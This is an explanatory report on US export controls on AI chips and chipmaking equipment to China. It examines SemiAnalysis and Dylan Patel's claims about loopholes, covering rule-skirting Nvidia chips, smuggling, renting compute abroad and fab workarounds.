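# SemiAnalysis and Dylan Patel on loopholes in US chip export controls

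## What were the US controls meant to do, and who is SemiAnalysis?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of processors that train and run artificial intelligence, and of the equipment and memory used to make them. These export controls forbid the sale of listed goods and technology, or permit it only under a government licence. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm and newsletter that Dylan Patel founded, has criticised the controls from the start. Between 2022 and 2025 its writers argued that officials had drafted them badly, that Chinese firms could easily get round them, and that the companies selling to China might know more about this than they admitted. SemiAnalysis usually calls the controls "sanctions".

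### What goes into an AI chip

The US government can cut off China's supply of AI chips at four points. The most direct is the sale of finished chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American companies, design many of the leading AI processors, and the government can forbid the sale of those processors to Chinese buyers.

Both companies have their chips made by a contract manufacturer, or foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan. A Chinese chip designer can use the same foundry, so a ban on Nvidia's products achieves little unless foundries must also turn away similarly powerful Chinese designs.

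Memory also matters, because a processor can calculate only on data that has reached it, and in large AI systems the data often arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the problem by stacking layers of memory, wiring them together vertically and placing the stack next to the processor. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, modern HBM delivers 3.35 terabytes a second, more than 130 times the 25 gigabytes a second of ordinary memory. Three companies supplied the whole HBM market in 2023: South Korea's SK Hynix (53 percent) and Samsung (38 percent), and the American firm Micron (9 percent).

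The last point is chipmaking equipment, the machines that print, deposit, etch and inspect circuits inside a factory (a "fab"). Lithography machines do the printing. The newest use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and China has never had access to them. Older ones use deep ultraviolet light (DUV). ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography, while Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American firms Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the other machines. A country with enough of this equipment, and the skill to run it, can in time make its own processors and memory, so a ban on finished chips alone would be temporary.

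### Why Washington chose computing power

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of the most advanced processors, and most of the firms that can supply them, or the tools needed to make them, are in the United States and a few allied countries. According to CSIS, this gave Washington an unusual opportunity. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Officials called their approach "small yard, high fence," meaning they would severely restrict a narrow set of goods and leave other trade alone.

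The US government gave military reasons for the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, announced the first rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS linked advanced chips to weapons of mass destruction, faster military planning, autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Chinese citizens. In *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024), it said it aimed to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a self-sufficient Chinese chip industry.

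The controls can fall short on one of those objectives and still meet another. If a Chinese factory makes a respectable phone processor without EUV machines, the effort to hold back chipmaking has clearly suffered, but Chinese AI laboratories may still be severely short of processors. Much of the later disagreement over whether the controls "failed" depends on which objective the speaker has in mind.

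The policy also rests on a bet about timing. In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) reported that the prevailing view in government was that access to computing power over the next few years would decide the global order for decades. They wrote that the rules are justified if this view is right, but that if AI takes longer to matter to the world economy, the rules are shortsighted and will hurt American companies in the long run.

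### The legal tools

BIS can restrict a sale in several ways, and many of the loopholes SemiAnalysis later described depend on the differences between them.

Exporters need a licence to send products on the Commerce Control List to certain countries. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. A "presumption of denial" means that BIS expects to refuse, while "case-by-case review" means that the outcome is open.

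The Entity List names organisations that can receive US-controlled goods only under licence, even where a neighbouring company could buy the same goods without one. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments jointly decide which organisations to add.

An end-use control restricts a product only when the buyer will use it for a named purpose. Under the 2022 rules an American toolmaker could sell many ordinary etching machines to a Chinese fab that made older chips, but needed a licence if the fab made any of the following:

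- logic chips (processors) with modern non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, the nanometre figure being the industry's label for a generation of manufacturing, with smaller meaning newer;
- DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, at a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash storage with 128 layers or more.

So the seller has to know, or take on trust, what happens inside the customer's building.

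US export controls also apply to some goods made abroad. Under the US-content ("de minimis") threshold, they cover a foreign-made product if its American content exceeds a set share. The foreign direct product rule also covers certain foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. Both rules matter a great deal for ASML and Tokyo Electron, which are not American companies.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

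The first package, released on 7 October 2022, covered high-performance chips and the computers containing them, goods for Chinese supercomputers, chipmaking equipment, and anything destined for a fab that met the technical thresholds above. Licence applications for Chinese-owned fabs faced a presumption of denial, while those for fabs owned by foreign multinationals were reviewed case by case. Americans also needed a licence to do work that helped any of these fabs.

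BIS's test for chips had two parts, which SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* quoted that autumn. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 for computing performance. The score, now known as total processing performance (TPP), is the chip's rated trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations.

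BIS rewrote the test on 17 October 2023, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). It dropped the link-speed condition, kept the performance limit and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The limits are 4,800 for TPP and 5.92 for performance density, and exceeding either one can bring a chip under control. Patel and colleagues calculate both figures for Nvidia's H100. Its rating of 1,978.9 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives a TPP of 15,831, and its area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 19.4. Both are more than three times the limit. Nvidia's H20, a model for the Chinese market, stayed below both limits.

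The same package extended the licence requirement to companies anywhere in the world with a Chinese parent and covered more types of chipmaking equipment. It also put two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, on the Entity List. Foundries now needed a licence to ship chips to those designers. The Netherlands had meanwhile agreed to restrict ASML's most advanced DUV machines.

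On 2 December 2024, BIS controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the first time, starting with the HBM2E generation. It also added controls on 24 more types of equipment and three types of chipmaking software, and put 140 organisations on the Entity List, including fabs, toolmakers and investment companies. For specified foreign-made equipment, it cut the US-content threshold to zero, so US rules could apply to a machine that contained any American integrated circuit.

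The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 regulated sales of AI chips to almost the entire world. It sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 close allies could buy freely, subject to conditions on who owned the buyer. China and the other countries under US arms embargoes, plus Macau, could in effect buy nothing. Countries in the middle tier faced quotas. Each could install the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, not counting allowances for approved companies and small orders. Patel and colleagues calculated that one cloud company building a cluster of about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would use up a country's entire quota.

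Two days before companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

BIS both loosened and tightened the controls in 2026. In January it introduced case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In November it formally removed most of the Diffusion rule and began requiring licences for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

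### What SemiAnalysis sells

Patel started SemiAnalysis as a one-man venture and has built it up since 2020. The firm's *Dylan Patel* page lists him as founder, chief executive and chief analyst. By December 2026 SemiAnalysis counted more than 318,000 newsletter subscribers, most of whom pay nothing. Longport's *Both Analyst and Investor* reports that full access costs $500 a year and that the newsletter brings in only a fraction of the firm's revenue. Revenue was about $20 million in 2025, and the firm expected more than $100 million in 2026.

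SemiAnalysis earns most of its income by selling research and data to institutions. Its *Core Research* reports are meant for investors, chip companies and policy teams, and regularly cover export controls. The firm also sells forecasting models as spreadsheets, which are not included in a newsletter subscription. One of these, the *Wafer Fab Equipment Model*, predicts sales of chipmaking machines, with China as a separate market. SemiAnalysis markets it to investors taking positions in ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

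This matters to anyone checking the firm's claims. An article may estimate how many processors Huawei shipped, for example, while only paying clients can see the spreadsheet behind the estimate. The general method is public. SemiAnalysis' *Accelerator & HBM Model* estimates how many units of each processor the supply chain could produce, based on wafers started, packaging capacity booked and memory on order. It separately tracks how many units actually shipped, then reconciles the two figures. The method is sensible and covers both Nvidia's China models and Huawei's Ascend line, but an outsider cannot rerun it.

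The articles mix evidence of very different quality. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (2023), by Patel, Ahmad and Xie, discusses whether SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make 7-nanometre chips for Huawei in quantity. That depended on yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Some commentators put it at 10 percent, but Patel and colleagues thought it was good. They cited "soft remarks" from unnamed sources in China, a rumoured defect rate about twice TSMC's, and teardown images from TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, in which the structures looked clean. They also cited posts on Chinese forums suggesting that one phone performed much like another, which would be odd if SMIC were passing marginal chips. "None of this is bullet proof," they wrote. Elsewhere in the article they used ASML's own capacity plans, and in January 2025 they used SemiAnalysis's tracking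 of individual data centres to estimate that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of capacity.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in export controls, but that interest doesn't consistently favor stricter or looser rules. Longport names Nvidia among the kinds of company that buy the firm's research, and Nvidia loses sales when the rules tighten. Investors can profit from early warning of a new rule whether it is strict or lax. If the business influences the analysis, it probably encourages the firm to be early and dramatic. As safeguards, SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* (the page's spelling) requires staff to get approval for every personal trade, restricts hundreds of chip and AI securities, and says the firm issues no buy or sell ratings. Still, research and commercial interests are less clearly separated than at a university or think tank. The Information's *How Dylan Patel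 and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley* (2026) describes Patel as a hybrid of media, tech and investing, and AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research* reports a 2026 research partnership with the fund company Tema ETFs. Patel told The Information that Nvidia once briefly barred him from its events over something he had published. Nvidia's chief executive later praised the firm's work from the stage.

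### A hawk who distrusts both sides

SemiAnalysis's writers sound like China hawks about the aim of the controls, though the firm does not fit the usual camps. Patel and colleagues wrote of Huawei's 2023 phone processor that they "cannot overstate how scary this is", and they listed 20 further restrictions, from DUV lithography machines to etching gases, that the West could use to stop China's chip industry. They added that they were not advocating any particular one. That disclaimer fits awkwardly with their statement a few lines earlier that leaving the controls as they stood was a significant threat to American security.

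They have little faith in the companies either. In the same article, they called ASML's explanation for its expansion plans, the regionalisation of supply chains, a "cover" for China's pursuit of independence in chipmaking. They have criticised the government's drafting since the first weeks, when they compared the regulations to Swiss cheese in the Biren article. But they don't welcome every tightening of the rules. They thought the Diffusion rule would make smuggling harder, but that it also amounted to "regulatory capture" by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, because its approval system suited the largest American cloud companies.

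The firm has written about China often. These articles mark some of the main turns in its argument:

- **Autumn 2022**, *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*: a Chinese designer trims its chip's specifications to get under the new limits.
- **29 January 2023**, *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*: Patel examines which DUV machines China can still buy.
- **12 September 2023**, *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*: Huawei's new phone processor leads the firm to declare that the controls are failing.
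- **15 January 2025**, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*: a guide to the worldwide licensing rule, with a complaint about whom it favours.
- **8 September 2025**, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*: HBM, more than the manufacture of processors, now limits Huawei's output of AI chips, a marked change from the verdict of 2023.

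## How did restricted computing power keep reaching China?

After October 2022, Chinese companies obtained American computing power in three main ways. They bought chips that Nvidia had designed to pass the export rules, they bought banned chips from smugglers, and they rented banned chips in other countries. The specially designed chips were legal, and so was most of the renting until November 2026.

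### Chips designed to fit the rule

The 2022 test covered only chips that reached both its performance and link-speed limits. Nvidia's A100 narrowly reached both, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the links to 400, kept the calculating speed the same and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made the same change to the H100 to create the H800. Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Wafer Wars* that the altered chips performed almost identically in real AI work and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them.

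BIS closed this loophole in October 2023 by dropping the link-speed condition. It also added a density limit, because a designer could otherwise have split a large chip into two halves, each with half the TPP, for the buyer to wire together. Each half also has half the area, so its density is the same as the original chip's.

On 24 October 2023, Patel and colleagues wrote that the new test was very strong and that Nvidia could not get round it with yet another chip for China. They argued that the density limit would push Nvidia back to something like its 2017 V100. Padding the chip with blank silicon wouldn't help, because the rule accounted for that. They concluded that no chip that passed the test could run large language models efficiently.

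Sixteen days later the firm reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) that Nvidia already had samples of three such chips. The firm said it was surprised that Nvidia had found a way around the restrictions. The most important chip was the H20. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 2,368. Dividing this by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9. Both figures are about half the main limits of 4,800 and 5.92.

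The H20 also falls outside a lower tier of the rule, under which BIS requires a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, almost certainly by design.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
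| H100 | 15,831 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,831 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,831 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 |

SemiAnalysis was partly right, since the H20's computing power did fall back to roughly that of the V100, which has a TPP of about 2,000. But the rule set no limit on memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100.

That matters because a language model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The chip does very little arithmetic with each parameter, so the speed of the memory limits how fast it can produce tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each, an H100 needs about 21 milliseconds to read them all once and an H20 about 17.5, so the H20 can produce about 19 percent more tokens a second for a single user. Patel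 and colleagues put the advantage at over 20 percent.

In training, by contrast, the chip processes thousands of tokens together and uses each parameter for all of them, so the limit is arithmetic speed, and the H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's. The same is largely true when a model reads a long prompt. The H20 was therefore excellent for answering questions but poor for training new models.

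### What DeepSeek had

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek became the best-known example of what these chips allowed. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model with results comparable to OpenAI's o1. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips and had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. This contradicted the many commentators who had decided that R1 needed hardly any hardware. Patel and colleagues pointed out that the widely quoted training cost of $6 million covered only the computing time for the main training run of an earlier model, V3.

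Patel and colleagues warned that 50,000 Hoppers are not the same as 50,000 H100s, because the Hopper generation also includes the H800 and H20. They counted about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s. If the other 30,000 were all H20s, the whole stock had the computing power of about 24,500 H100s, or about half that of 50,000 H100s.

Even that count is hard to check. Patel and colleagues wrote that they "believe" it, named no source, and referred readers to their paid model for detail. The hedge fund used some of the chips for trading. The 10,000 H100s are the hardest to explain, because Nvidia could not sell that chip to China without a licence. DeepSeek would have had to rent them, keep them abroad or buy smuggled ones. A safer conclusion is that DeepSeek had far more hardware than the $6 million figure implied, and that Nvidia could legally have sold it much of that hardware.

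### Should the United States sell such chips?

By April 2025 China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. That month the Commerce Department began requiring an export licence for the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

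Nvidia had meanwhile proposed the B30A, a version of its newer Blackwell processor with one die instead of two. This is the halved chip from the density example, with half the TPP and the same density, and it was well over the limits. The administration did not approve the B30A that year, but in December 2025 it chose to allow sales of the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has much faster memory. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026.

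Supporters of a ban, including former national security officials who wrote to the commerce secretary in July 2025, argued that the H20's fast memory made it well suited to running reasoning models. These models do much of their computation while answering, when fast memory matters most. Each H20 also gave China high-bandwidth memory that its own chipmakers were struggling to get.

Nvidia replied that a ban would hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in 2025 for selling China enough chips to make its developers dependent on American technology while withholding the best ones. This reasoning fits the H20 better than the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's computing power. It also assumes that China will accept this dependence, but Beijing's restrictions on the H20 suggest it won't.

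SemiAnalysis takes a position between the two. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) call themselves "strong believers in some restrictions" but want Chinese laboratories to keep renting American chips outside China. They would focus more on restricting chipmaking equipment, through the proposed MATCH Act.

### Smuggling

A ban also creates demand for smuggled chips. During the H20 ban, from April to July 2025, smugglers brought over $1 billion of AI chips into China, according to Financial Times reporting that Epoch AI cites.

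The usual method is to sell through a company in a country that can buy freely. In the largest case so far, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which moved many of them on to China through brokers. The front company was reportedly OBON, a Bangkok firm. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total.

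Inspections don't always catch smuggling. Gregory Allen, a CSIS researcher, told Congress in his *Written Testimony* that smugglers who learned of an inspection in advance had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

In November 2026 SemiAnalysis announced that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the chips made specially for the Chinese market. On 4 December, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) published part of the evidence in *No Red Flags*. They say that for years factories have shipped far more AI processors than data centres outside China have reported installing. Most of their sources are private, but they also use trade statistics, which they call "infallible".

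In those statistics, China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. The figures differ because China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it ships the product. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as Taiwanese and Taiwan counts it as a sale to Malaysia. The gap is therefore good evidence that servers reach China indirectly, but it can't show that these shipments are illegal, because the customs code also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China.

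Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues divide the value of the shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia by the number of units and get $350,000 to $450,000 each. They write that only one type of chip costs that much, but the unit must be a whole server. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips for at least $4.6 billion, paid about $34,000 a chip, or $270,000 for the eight in a typical AI server. Newer chips cost more and ordinary servers cost far less, so an average of $400,000 strongly suggests that the shipments were AI servers.

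Some of those AI servers may have been sold legally. Unit values jumped in 2026, the first full year in which Nvidia could sell H200s to China under licence. But 40,000 H200s would fill only 5,000 servers, worth about $2 billion at these prices. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspect trade in 2026, so licensed sales probably account for only a small part of it.

The larger problem is that the public figures for 2026 account for less than a third of the claimed 1.5 gigawatts. If $2.5 billion of servers needs a little over 100 megawatts, as in the Supermicro case, then the $11 billion in those figures needs about 450. Earlier years would add some capacity, and Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States, but their evidence for that is in the paid model.

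Epoch AI reached a lower figure using methods that others can inspect. It first added up publicly alleged smuggling cases, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It then adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. Separately, it estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the volume each one handled. The first method gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate was 660,000, roughly a third of China's computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

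Comparing this with SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts requires converting power into chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* assumes one kilowatt per chip. The Supermicro servers held about 80,000 chips, which implies at least 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would power at most 1.2 million chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 chips through 2025. For both figures to be right, smugglers would have had to move over 700,000 more in 2026, compared with 280,000 in all of 2025. That could have happened, given the jump in trade values, but SemiAnalysis's number looks high.

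Other evidence points to large-scale smuggling but doesn't establish how much there was. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

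Nvidia has changed its position on chip smuggling. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. In December 2026 he told a House committee that he had seen reports of smuggling, and he did not dispute them, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *Jensen Huang Admits Selling AI Chips to China Under Oath* (Tangermann, 2026). Tangermann presents this as an admission that Nvidia itself smuggled chips, which goes well beyond what Bloomberg reported. Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026).

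Nvidia also disputes one of the biggest cases. When it audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the 136,000 chips. It later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The roughly 50,000 chips in question make up almost 40 percent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of cases, but Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

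### Renting abroad

A Chinese company can use banned chips without bringing them into China. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia servers there and take the models back to China. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story, and Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's government was looking into it.

Export controls apply to the movement of goods, and a chip rented abroad never enters China. Grunewald explains that renting was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba on this basis. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to such chips through cloud companies. They linked Malaysia's data centre boom to the same practice.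 Malaysia's planned three gigawatts equalled Meta's worldwide capacity at the start of 2024, and they could think of no use for so much except AI.

The Diffusion rule was meant to close this route as well as smuggling. It let cloud companies sell Chinese customers the use of AI models, but not the training of the most powerful ones, defined as those needing at least 10^26 operations to train. Patel and colleagues doubted that anyone could enforce this limit. Companies would have to count the operations used to generate artificial training data, though no reliable method existed, and cloud providers would have to monitor customers who expected confidentiality.

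Patel and colleagues also found a loophole that smugglers could use. Any customer in a middle-tier country could buy the equivalent of 1,699 H100s a year without a licence, and those purchases did not count towards the country's quota of about 50,000. Thirty shell companies could therefore buy as much as the quota allowed without using any of it. They noted that Huawei had already used a complicated network of shell companies to buy chips and equipment.

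Their main complaint was about who would benefit. A large American cloud company with general approval could build in middle-tier countries if it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled computing power in the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. Microsoft, Google and Amazon could meet these limits, though Microsoft's plans in Malaysia brought it right up to the limit. Oracle was far over the limits, and smaller local companies faced the quotas.

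The November 2026 rule takes a narrower approach. As Morrison Foerster explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. That is equivalent to about 758 H100s, a small cluster by current standards. Operators can't avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites. Those already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers.

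A week before this rule took effect, SemiAnalysis opposed strict limits on renting in response to the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that had passed the House. In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel and colleagues argue that renting sends the profits to American companies and lets the United States watch what Chinese laboratories are doing and cut them off almost instantly. They add that renting makes China slightly less eager to use its own chips, and that American start-ups depend on the open models and software that Chinese laboratories publish.

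The firm had explained part of this logic in January 2025, when it wrote that the Diffusion rule deliberately left ByteDance some access to increase China's dependence on the United States. It has become much less critical of the rule, which it once called regulatory capture, and wrote in a later article that "Biden style diffusion rules make the most sense".

BIS (2026) takes the opposite view of renting, saying in its announcement that remote access should not become a way around the restrictions on physical shipments. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power, which gives BIS a reason to worry.

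The claim that Washington can monitor how rented chips are used is also doubtful. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a "know your customer" scheme, which would require cloud companies to identify their clients.

The threat to cut off access works best against a company that needs rented chips every day to serve its users. It is much less effective against a laboratory that rents them to train a model, because the laboratory can take a copy of the finished model home, as the engineers in Malaysia planned to do, and cutting off the chips afterwards won't get it back.

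## Why did SemiAnalysis say the equipment controls were easy to evade?

China has also been learning to make advanced chips at home. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor, the Kirin 9000S, that SMIC had made on its 7-nanometre production line without EUV machines. Patel and colleagues judged the chip comparable to Qualcomm phone chips that were one to two years old. SemiAnalysis concluded that the equipment controls were set at the wrong level and that nobody was enforcing them.

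### Making 7-nanometre chips with older machines

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and put water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image, a technique called immersion. Even so, one exposure can't print lines much closer together than about 80 nanometres, but the finest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip needs roughly half that spacing.

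Chipmakers get round this by multi-patterning. In the simplest version, they print every other line with one mask, then print the lines in between with a second. The second pattern has to land within a couple of nanometres of its intended place. Engineers call this alignment error "overlay", and ASML's 1980i series of DUV machines keeps it low enough for the job. Patel and colleagues pointed out that TSMC had used the original 1980i to make more than 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres.

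Patel and colleagues estimated that the extra exposures needed to run a 5-nanometre process without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography accounts for about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by 17 or 18 percent, which they rounded to 20. Additional defects would raise it further, but a heavily subsidised company can absorb the increase.

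The Dutch restrictions of 2023 covered machines with an overlay below 1.5 nanometres, which left out the 1980i. That October BIS extended the American limit to 2.4 nanometres, which covered the 1980i, and claimed authority over any such machine containing American technology. But the rule applied only to fabs making advanced chips. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC could still receive the machines at all its fabs except the two where it made 7-nanometre chips. China had built or was building more than 100 fabs, and ASML told investors that the change would affect "a handful".

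Most other chipmaking equipment had no equivalent limit. The machines that deposit, etch, clean and measure can usually serve either a 28-nanometre or a 7-nanometre line, so a Chinese company could order them for permitted production and use them for restricted production. In September 2023 Patel and colleagues accused SMIC of lying to its suppliers in this way, and suggested that some people at those suppliers might know.

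SemiAnalysis offered no direct evidence that the controls were being evaded. The Kirin 9000S proves that older machines are good enough, but SMIC could have made it with equipment bought before the controls, or under licences that SemiAnalysis complained in the same article Washington was still granting. Those licences were a policy failure, and buyers could use them without deceiving anyone.

### The loopholes SemiAnalysis found in 2024

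A year later, SemiAnalysis's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described a much more specific case. Two SMIC fabs were joined by a "wafer bridge", an enclosed link with an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building was on the Entity List and worked on advanced processors. The other officially ran only older processes and could import most equipment freely.

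The bridge makes end-use controls very hard to police. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, so a wafer can cross to the unlisted building for one etch and then come back. The etching machine never moves, so an inspector would find it at the address on the paperwork. A cruder method is to have equipment delivered to a warehouse and move it later.

SemiAnalysis found the same arrangement among companies linked to Huawei. Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up working with gallium nitride, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced processors. Another unlisted company, Shenzhen Pensun, had a new fab next to SMIC. Patel and his colleagues said both belonged to a network of processor, memory, materials and chipmaking equipment companies that Huawei had assembled through acquisitions and start-ups. Huawei and its backers could set up new companies faster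 than officials could list them.

Much of this evidence came from satellite photographs, which can show that two buildings are side by side and connected, and roughly when construction finished, but not which machines are inside, whether restricted wafers cross the bridge, or who controls the companies. Patel and colleagues filled that gap by rhetorically asking whether readers believed that the neighbouring buildings shared nothing. This falls well short of proof in any particular case, but it is still a strong criticism of the rule, because the rule depended on a separation that nobody outside the buildings could check.

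Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, 27 percent more than in 2023 and up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. Together with SMIC and CXMT, China's leading memory maker, it would rank second, behind TSMC. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

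The $7.3 billion total depends on which companies belong to Huawei, and Patel and colleagues called their own corporate family tree incomplete. The total also doesn't show how much of the equipment went to forbidden uses. It measures purchases the controls allowed, and an unlisted company that buys an unrestricted machine and uses it as promised has broken no rule.

The rules were also badly drafted in a way that let American suppliers ship equipment from abroad that they could not ship from the United States. Lam Research could not send a certain etching chamber, needed for the newest 2-nanometre transistors, from its American factories to an advanced Chinese fab. It could legally ship the same chamber from Malaysia, even to a company on the Entity List, as long as no American helped make, sell, install or service it. A machine built abroad could stay below the ordinary US-content threshold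 of 25 percent. Applied Materials and KLA had similar operations in Singapore. "Any rational company would do the same," Patel and colleagues wrote.

CXMT escaped the controls even more simply. The 2022 rules covered its DRAM process because the half-pitch, which is half the distance between repeating features, was within the restricted range. In 2023 BIS changed how to calculate half-pitch, which put the same process a nanometre or two above the limit. CXMT also began calling it a 19-nanometre process, having previously used 17 or 18.5. Patel and colleagues noted that Applied Materials had earned over $3 billion from CXMT and hinted that lobbying explained the new formula, but they gave no evidence of a connection.

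The last gap was that, according to Patel and colleagues, the controls did not cover the components of chipmaking machines. They were strictest on AI chips and looser on the machines that make them. China could not buy an EUV machine, for instance, but no rule stopped Zeiss, the German company that makes its optics, from selling China the optics alone. A Chinese toolmaker could therefore import the parts it found hardest to make and build the rest itself. Patel and colleagues thought fewer than 100 components, from specific suppliers, mattered enough to restrict.

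### Did the controls hurt the equipment makers?

Meanwhile, American toolmakers were lobbying for looser rules. In a 2024 letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Zoe Lofgren and Senator Alex Padilla, both California Democrats, warned that some companies risked a "death spiral" in which lost sales would reduce research spending, leading to weaker products and more lost sales.

Patel and colleagues called this absurd. In the two years after October 2022, the big equipment makers kept their revenue near record levels during an industry downturn, raised their gross margins and increased research spending. Their shares beat the main semiconductor index. Executives sounded far calmer with investors than their lobbyists did in Washington. Gary Dickerson, the chief executive of Applied Materials, said the rules had closed off more than 10 percent of the Chinese market, yet the company had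 outgrown its industry for a fifth straight year. Lam's chief financial officer said the company's largest customer, a Chinese maker of flash memory, "went away in '23" and that other business replaced it within about a year.

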